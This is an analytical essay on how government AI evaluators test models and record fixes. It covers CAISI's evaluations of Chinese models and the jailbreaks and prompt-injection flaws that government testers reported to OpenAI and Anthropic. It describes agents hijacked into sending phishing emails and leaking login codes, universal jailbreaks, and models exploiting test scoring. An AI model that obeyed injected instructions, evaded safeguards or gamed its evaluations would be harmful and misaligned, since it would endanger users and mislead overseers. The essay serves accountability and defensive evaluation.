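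The weapons laboratories have a much better record to work from than AI evaluators do. Los Alamos keeps tens of millions of documents, including measurements from past explosions, but its scientists can no longer test a complete weapon by setting it off. AI evaluators can run the actual model thousands of times, but they have few past disasters they can use to check whether a high score predicts real harm. They also have no equivalent of the military requirements for a warhead, so there is no agreed standard for what their methods must be adequate to test.

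Poor methods also tend to skew the two kinds of assessment in different directions. When a weapons laboratory knows that its simulations are poor, its uncertainty grows and its confidence in the weapon falls. When an AI evaluator does too little to elicit a model's capabilities, the model looks safer, so the evaluator has more need to explain what it did not try.

The nuclear assessment's timetable would not work for AI models. In 2021 the stockpile had seven weapon types, which age over decades, and congressional staff told GAO that it was useful to compare the main conclusions from year to year. AI developers replace their models within months, so a 14-month process would often end with a report on a model that few people still used. Validation teams also have a legal right to all the relevant weapons data, while an AI evaluator that relies on voluntary agreements gets only what the company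 allows.

The weapons law requires every reporting official to identify and discuss anything that reduced their ability to make an accurate assessment. AI evaluators could use this provision almost unchanged. The memorandum had no equivalent. With one, the institute would have had to tell the president if a developer had refused to provide a model without its safeguards, or had handed it over two days before release.

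## The US evaluations of Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

The US centre depends on American developers for early access to their models, but it can download most of the leading Chinese models because they are open-weight. Its fullest published evaluations are of Chinese models, mainly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, as the centre was then called, to evaluate them and publish the results. The plan also directed it to assess international competition in AI, so the evaluations cover how countries compare as well as risks.

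CAISI published the first of these evaluations, of DeepSeek's models, on 30 September 2025. The report was 69 pages long, according to *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025). Many readers probably saw only NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built the others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' online services, but this can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the other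 models' weights are not public.

The press release gives no individual scores for the thirteen benchmarks that measured performance, but CAISI listed eight of those scores in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Benchmark | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
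|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

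NIST summarised the largest gaps, in software and cyber tasks, by saying that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model. The American model led by 12 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, or 22 per cent more tasks, and by 33.5 points on Cybench, or 84 per cent more. The security news site iHLS wrote that the American model completed up to 80 per cent more tasks, whereas MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek was 20 per cent behind. Officials who each saw only one of these summaries could get very different impressions of the gap.

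The table also shows that V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American model released on the most similar terms, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on the two cyber tests.

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini was on average 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 benchmarks. MeriTalk misreported this as DeepSeek costing 35 per cent more. If GPT-5-mini costs $65 for work that costs $100 with V3.1, then V3.1 is 54 per cent more expensive.

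In one set of security tests, CAISI used the models as agents, which can act through tools such as email, and tried to hijack them with malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

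The press release does not give the rates behind the "12 times" figure, which could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 96 against 8. For one attack, Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models.

CAISI also tested whether the models would comply with openly malicious requests when the user applied a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of the requests and the American models to 8 per cent. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent and 5 to 12 per cent, which presumably cover different models or requests. The release does not give the number of requests. The gap is so wide that this hardly affects the ranking, but readers would need the number to judge whether a drop from 94 to, say, 88 per cent in DeepSeek's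 next version was a real improvement.

NIST said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, in one dataset DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

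NIST also warned that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. But CAISI's December figures show that, a month after its release, Kimi K2 had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. This implies that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

### The Secretary's version

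Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's claims were narrower than Lutnick's. According to the release, the evaluators had noted that DeepSeek's security problems and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick described the danger as certain and extended it to all foreign AI, although CAISI had tested three models from one company. He also left out the areas where results were close, such as general knowledge, where V3.1 was about one point behind on MMLU-Pro.

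MeriTalk printed Lutnick's words beside the report's disclaimers. CAISI had written that including particular models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". It had also warned that its results were preliminary and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The first disclaimer reads like standard caution from a measurement agency, but it seems at odds with a release that opens by stating that DeepSeek lags behind. Lutnick did not pass on the warning about methods, which was more important.

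Anyone could check his statement against the report because both were public. If CAISI had sent the report only to him, the president and Congress might have received only his version. The rule on unaltered transmission prevents this in the nuclear weapons assessment.

Members of Congress soon used the results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. The hijacking results are a good reason to keep these models away from official email. But CAISI tested downloaded weights, so its results do not show what DeepSeek's own app does with users' data.

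### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its Kimi K2 evaluation five weeks after the model's release, as a short web page that used the same method as the DeepSeek report. It found that Kimi K2 was the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. But the gains were uneven, with Kimi K2 scoring no higher than V3.1 on Cybench and 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. CAISI gave no margins of error, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

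Kimi K2 agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones. It also ran R1 and R1-0528 on the new questions, so readers could compare the three models on the same questions.

CAISI (2026) made larger changes for its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It combined the benchmark results into a single score, using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, so its chance is even when the task's difficulty equals its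 ability.

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 14, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models against their release dates and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

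A lag in months is much easier for a minister to understand than nine percentages, but it depends on how the evaluators weight the tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields and, within each field, to every benchmark. V4 was at least 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on three of the nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) and PortBench (software). On the other six it was within about seven points. Because cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, those three tests carried about half the weight. With all nine benchmarks weighted equally, the three would have carried a third, and the lag might have looked shorter. CAISI's choice is defensible, since the three mathematics tests were so easy for all these models that the scores barely differed.

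CAISI also began to give each combined score a 95 per cent interval. V4 scored 800 plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 plus or minus 46. If the errors are independent, the 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54 points, so CAISI was right to call the two models similar. But it gave no range for its eight-month estimate or for the individual benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) supplied most of the missing margins of error two months later. V4's 44 per cent on PortBench had a standard error of 5.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 54 per cent.

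One of the weakest numbers was V4's 32 per cent on the only cyber benchmark. CAISI estimated it from part of the 285 challenges and said so in a note under the table.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it near the older GPT-5. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark to rule out a mistake in its set-up. It had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

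The finding on cost had reversed in the seven months since the September report, so an official still relying on that report would have been wrong about the price of Chinese AI. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model of comparable ability and price, and compared costs only on tasks that both models solved.

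The V4 evaluation did not cover hijacking, malicious requests or political content, so readers could not learn from it whether the new model still had the security problems reported in DeepSeek's models in 2025.

### Disputes over the comparisons

The harshest critic of the 2025 report was Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without safeguards and so has an interest in the question. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that CAISI had no evidence of spyware or hidden malicious code in the models, and accused it of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which does not.

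The press release does not make this important distinction. Hartford is wrong that CAISI included no other open models, because it included gpt-oss. His complaint about jailbreaking is stronger. He claims that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, and the release gives only a combined figure of 8 per cent for the American models. Separate figures for each model would have shown whether the problem lay with DeepSeek or with open models in general.

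Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. The AI Action Plan's instructions concerned malign foreign influence, which explains the omission. Without those tests, however, the political results cannot show which country's models are more biased overall.

His objection to private benchmarks is harder to settle, because keeping the questions secret stops outsiders from reproducing the results but also keeps the questions new to the models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This fits CAISI's estimate of eight months and suggests that public tests alone would have overstated V4's capabilities.

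The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the US and China widening, while an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis showed it staying about the same. It added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Tveit Ihle's result supports CAISI on the size of the gap, but not on whether it is growing. CAISI does not seem to have replied directly to either critic.

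CAISI's own publications give further reasons for caution. It tests Chinese models from their weights but most American ones through online services, which may have extra filters. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI acknowledged that tests through the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

CAISI has also warned that a system that resists known hijacking attacks can still have weaknesses that an attacker will find by probing it. A low hijacking rate for an American model is therefore weaker evidence of security than a high rate for a Chinese model is of vulnerability. CAISI searched the logs of its agent tests for cheating and found several cases in which models had come across solutions or exploited the scoring, either of which can inflate a score.

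### Advice in place of a fix

The DeepSeek press release and the two later evaluations contain no advice on what to do about the results. The evaluators had little influence over the developers, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Senator Ted Budd saw the public as the audience for the evaluations. In June 2026, after reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing, Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials that CAISI's research helped developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

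Avoiding these models is the simplest mitigation, but many organisations will use them anyway because they are cheap and capable. A section on mitigation could start by distinguishing between the ways of using a model. Agencies could be told not to put official data into DeepSeek's app. Running the weights on an agency's own servers would deal with that risk, but the model would be just as easy to hijack, and Ticong notes that its political censorship appears to be built into the weights.

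To reduce hijacking, CAISI could advise users not to give an agent access to passwords, or to require a person's approval before it sends email or runs a program. Hartford suggests using a separate "guard" model to filter the main model's prompts and answers. CAISI could repeat its attacks with each of these measures in place and publish the new rates, without needing DeepSeek's cooperation. It could also test repairs by others, such as DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version from Huawei and Zhejiang University that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

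The same measures would do little against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can run the model without a guard and strip out its refusals, so the advice has to go to potential victims instead. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A mitigation section could have listed, for small organisations, which of the 32 steps ordinary monitoring or software updates would have stopped.

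Federal agencies could use CAISI's advice when deciding whether to buy an AI model. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, buys AI. For each Chinese model that an agency wanted to use, CAISI could recommend conditions, and a named official at the agency could accept the remaining risk or refuse the purchase. The decision would need an expiry date, since DeepSeek went from V3.1 to V4 Pro in less than a year.

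## Flaws reported to OpenAI and Anthropic, and how a fix is recorded

CAISI had little influence over the developers of the Chinese models it tested, but OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies. On 12 September 2025 each company published an account of the results. These are the fullest public descriptions of how a government evaluator's findings led to fixes, but the companies chose what to include.

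### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its team could learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security vulnerabilities in July 2025. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to.

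CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections in the product would block an attack. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. If CAISI had recorded the flaws as harmless after its first look, it would have had to raise their severity later.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the only repair time in either company's account. But OpenAI does not give the number of attempts behind the 50 per cent success rate or mention a retest. Even five new attempts would have been informative, because an attack that still worked half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

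### Biological safeguards at OpenAI

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including the monitors that block dangerous answers. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

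The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of fix or how long the fixes took.

OpenAI had published a more exact number in July in its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI, four rounds of government testing and patching turned up seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The company said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers for further testing. It therefore declared the problems fixed before outside retesting was complete.

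The September account partly fills this gap. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is better evidence than a list of patches, because the institute had kept attacking the system as it changed. But it is a judgement on the system as a whole, so readers cannot tell which of the reported flaws OpenAI had fixed. It also implies that universal attacks were still possible.

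OpenAI said of the remaining attacks that anyone who set off so many flags would probably be banned. It had switched off these bans for UK AISI's testers, so their results could not show whether the bans worked. OpenAI had tested the bans separately by sending its enforcement staff two days of traffic from its own testing campaign, and the staff banned every tester active on those days.

### Anthropic's classifiers

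Anthropic gave both governments access to several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts to jailbreak its Claude models. The testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) sorts the findings into five groups.

| Kind of weakness | Anthropic's response |
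|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that mislead a model) | Patched the vulnerabilities |
| A universal jailbreak that evaded the usual detection | Restructured the safeguards |
| Harmful requests in code or cipher | Improved detection |
| Other disguised harmful content | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak produced by an automated attack system | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

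Restructuring the safeguards may have been the most thorough response, since it was meant to address a whole class of weaknesses, but it is also the hardest to check. An evaluator can test a patch by repeating the attack that led to it, but testing restructured safeguards requires inventing new attacks of the same kind.

Anthropic does not report success rates, repair times, retest results or how many vulnerabilities the testers found. It does say the teams were in touch daily during critical phases, so it probably heard about most of the vulnerabilities quickly.

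### Who declared the problems fixed

The companies themselves said the problems were fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Neither notice includes a finding or a retest result.

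The two governments presumably had no serious objection to the posts, since they were recommending them. They had good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but they could have said how many flaws they had reported, how many they had retested and how many attacks still worked.

In April 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. UK AISI also reported the jailbreak in its own evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

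In its next paragraph, OpenAI says that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from testing campaigns by other outside experts. An official reading quickly could easily take this to include UK AISI's jailbreak, whose status was "action taken, result unknown".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and then retests. This is the right order, but OpenAI carries out all three steps itself. It also decided, on the recommendation of its own Safety Advisory Group, that the model's safeguards were sufficient for general release.

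### How accident investigators and auditors record a fix

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. It gives each one a public status that combines "open" or "closed" with a judgement on the response. "Open—Acceptable Response" means the recipient has a satisfactory plan but has not finished carrying it out, and "Closed—Acceptable Action" means the recipient has finished. "Closed—Unacceptable Action" means the board has stopped pursuing the matter although the recipient did not do what was needed, so the hazard may be unchanged.

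The board assigns these labels itself. If CAISI and UK AISI had used them in September 2025, they would have labeled Anthropic's work on the automated jailbreak "Open—Acceptable Response". They might have labeled OpenAI's one-day repair "Closed—Acceptable Action", but only after CAISI had seen evidence that it worked. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have stayed open.

GAO, the congressional auditor, uses simpler labels. A recommendation is open, partially addressed, closed as implemented or closed as not implemented, and GAO publishes each one's status on its website. It also calculates the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented after four years, which in recent years has mostly been between 70 and 80 per cent. The NTSB has long put its own rate at more than 80 per cent, though the two bodies count different things over different periods.

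Such rates depend heavily on which cases an organisation leaves out. Suppose an evaluator has reported 100 flaws and closed 50 of them, 40 satisfactorily. It could claim a success rate of 80 per cent, based on the closed cases, or 40 per cent, based on all of them. An AI evaluator should probably publish the rate for all cases, after 30 and 90 days, because few models stay in use for four years.

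Both bodies mainly record whether the recipient did what they recommended, but the danger can remain even after the recipient complies. For example, an airline may install a recommended warning system and its pilots may ignore the warnings. The NTSB cannot recreate a crash to test whether the danger is gone, but an AI evaluator can usually repeat an attack within hours. The evaluator therefore has much less excuse for closing a finding just because the developer has acted.

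### A specimen record

The record below concerns an invented flaw in an invented email assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden instructions in incoming email made the assistant send a private file to an outsider in 12 of 60 attempts (six attacks, ten attempts each) |
| Model version | Example Assistant 4, release of 2 March 2026, public service, all safeguards on |
| Severity | High: an outsider could obtain private files, and the user would see no warning |
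| Mitigation decision and reason | Necessary. The evaluator's head of security testing decided this on 9 March, because one attempt in five succeeded |
| Developer's response | Accepted the finding on 10 March and added a filter on 13 March |
| Retest | On 20 March the evaluator repeated the six attacks on the 13 March release, with 0 successes in 60 attempts |
| Residual risk | On average, the six attacks could still succeed up to about 5 per cent of the time; nobody has tried other attacks |
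| Who accepted it | The developer's head of security, for the public service; a department's chief information officer, for official email (both on 23 March) |
| Status | Closed for the 13 March release, on the strength of the evaluator's retest |
| Review date | 22 June 2026, or the next release if that comes first |

On 13 March the status would have been "open, fix reported" and would have stayed so until the evaluator tested the filter. NSM-25's mitigation clause called for the decision and conclusions on how well the fix worked, but not for most of the other fields.

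The record needs the exact version because one product name can cover more than one model. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. If the record were only "GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed", a department could not tell whether the software on its computers had the fix.

The evaluator should also fill in the reason when it decides that no mitigation is necessary. Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether the evaluator decided against mitigation or overlooked it. The auditors had this problem with the neglected repairs at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

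There are two entries for accepting residual risk because the developer can accept a risk for its own service but not for a government department. Developers already write something similar for themselves. In the ChatGPT Agent card, OpenAI listed several remaining risks and explained why it considered each acceptable. One was that users might collect dangerous biological information piece by piece. OpenAI judged this risk low because the agent had not significantly helped novices in a test.

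That evidence is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect. On questions about one toxin, people without the agent scored 44.7 per cent on average and people with it scored 50.5 per cent. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Participants also had only an hour for each quiz, but the risk was that someone would gather information over many sessions. OpenAI's decision may still have been right, but whoever accepts a residual risk should be able to see these limits alongside the description of the risk.

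### What 60 failed attacks can prove

In the specimen, 12 of 60 attack attempts (20 per cent) succeeded before the fix. If the filter had no effect, the chance of 60 failures in a row would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or less than one in 600,000. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the filter made a difference.

It cannot conclude that the success rate is now zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

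(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The retest is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. This is a one-sided 95 per cent bound, because only the highest plausible rate matters here. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. At a rate of 4.9 per cent, an attacker who could keep trying would have an even chance of getting in within 14 attempts.

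It would take about 300 failures in a row to lower the limit to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. A single success in the 60 attempts would raise the limit to almost 8 per cent. An evaluator should decide how many attempts to make before the retest begins, or it may be tempted to stop while the result still looks good.

The 5 per cent limit is also an average over the six attacks. The evaluator tried each attack only ten times, without success, so any one of them could work up to 26 per cent of the time. A sensible attacker would use the one that works best. For a serious flaw, the evaluator should therefore give the limit for each attack as well as the overall limit.

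These figures cover only attacks that someone tried. Results on the six old attacks are a poor guide to how the filter will handle new ones, especially if the developer used those six to build it. OpenAI says it used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitors and to measure them, but it does not say whether it held some back for the measurement. If it held none back, a good score could mean that the monitors had learned to recognise those particular jailbreaks.

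The evaluator can avoid this by holding back some of its attacks until the retest, or by giving a second team a fixed amount of time to find new ones. Automated searches can add many more attempts. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Whether any of these tests resembles a real attack is a separate question.

An evaluator may need fewer trials to confirm that an ordinary software flaw is fixed, because engineers who remove the faulty code can inspect the change and explain why the attack no longer works. They can't explain the effect of a filter or retraining in the same way, so the evaluator has to rely much more on repeated trials.

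### Disputed findings

A developer may agree that a test produced a certain answer but deny that the answer was dangerous. OpenAI had to make this judgement in a separate test of ChatGPT Agent, for which it recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it had either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many it had patched.

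A developer that disputes a finding may well be right. The NTSB marks a recommendation "Closed—Reconsidered" when the recipient persuades it that the recommendation was mistaken. GAO's reports include the agency's objections and GAO's reply. An AI evaluator could likewise record the developer's argument, and close the finding if the argument holds up.

Further testing can settle some disputes. For example, if the email assistant's developer says the attacks succeeded only because the testers' accounts were exempt from bans, the evaluator can repeat the attacks from ordinary accounts. If only one of 60 succeeds, the evaluator should lower the severity rating but keep both results, since a patient attacker might find a way to avoid a ban.

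If the two sides still disagree, the record should list the flaw as "open, disputed", include both positions and name the official who will decide what the government does. The evaluator also needs access to the model after the fix, and could secure this in its agreement with the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have already renegotiated their 2024 agreements with the US centre to match its directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

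### Models already in use

ChatGPT Agent was already available to the public when CAISI found the two flaws. OpenAI counts the one business day it gives for the fix from CAISI's report, but users had been exposed since the release. For a released model, the record should therefore include the date the flaw first reached users and the result of any search for earlier attacks. OpenAI does not mention such a search. In the specimen, users were exposed to the flaw for 11 days, from 2 to 13 March.

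While working on a proper repair, the developer may also need a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature or limiting it to a few customers. The status should then be "open, temporary measure in place", because the flaw will return when the feature is restored.

Evaluators will face this situation more often if developers stop giving them models before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that UK AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 in advance. The institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Only selected American organisations could use the model at that point, which limited how many people a flaw could affect.

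### New versions and new attacks

A fix can also disappear when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on its tests of biological questions. In the most severe category, the share of unsafe responses rose by more than a third, from 4.2 to 5.7 per cent. These tests left out the separate monitors, so the product as a whole may have been no less safe. But an official who knew only that GPT-5.5 had passed could not assume that GPT-5.6 Sol would.

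The version of a model that outsiders test before release may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI said that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had assessed two preliminary versions of GPT-5.5 that were slightly different from the final model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final model.

The simplest rule is to reopen every closed high-severity finding when a new version appears, mark it "not yet retested", and rerun the stored attacks. Much of this can be automated. If an old attack works, the evaluator should keep the original record and add to it, so readers can see that the flaw has come back.

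A new attack method can reopen a finding even if the model has not changed. In February 2026, five months after the two companies described their repairs, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An evaluator that kept a list of closed findings would have had reason to retest every jailbreak fix on the list before its review date.

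## What the UK AI Security Institute tells ministers and the public

UK AISI published few of its results in its first two years. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had published two detailed evaluations, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from late 2024. The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies".

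### From Downing Street to a ministry

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million and promised it the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

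The Taskforce had other ties to Downing Street. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Matt Clifford was helping to represent the Prime Minister at the AI Safety Summit when the UK government made him vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. According to the Taskforce's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the Prime Minister announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models.

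In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department had one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute's research would inform British and international policymaking.

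The government announced that the Taskforce's chair would have a direct line to the Prime Minister, but that arrangement may not apply to the people who have led the institute since. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete was its chief executive a year later. The institute may also have moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. One GOV.UK page places it there, but that page may be out of date.

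### What reaches ministers

The official statements about briefings are very general. "Government channels" could mean a briefing for the Prime Minister or an email between two analysts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, disclosed an estimate of AI progress that the institute had made internally in February. It did not say whether any minister saw the estimate before publication.

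The most specific example comes from a story by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, which reported that the Prime Minister received the institute's findings on a new OpenAI model before the institute published them on 1 December 2026. On 30 November, he had said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. If the story is right, findings can reach the head of government before they are published. The story does not show whether he also received the long list of caveats that came with these findings.

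Some findings therefore seem to reach senior officials, but none of these statements mentions a deadline like the one in NSM-25, a rule against shortening the evaluators' text, or an official who has to respond. The institute's posts also don't include the contents of the briefings or the decisions that followed them.

### The Trends Report

The institute published its first overview for general readers, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. On average, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. The press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

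According to the release, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak also rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The measure is useful because it shows how much work an attack takes, but one expert could still find a jailbreak in less than a working day and then share the method. The safeguards of every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

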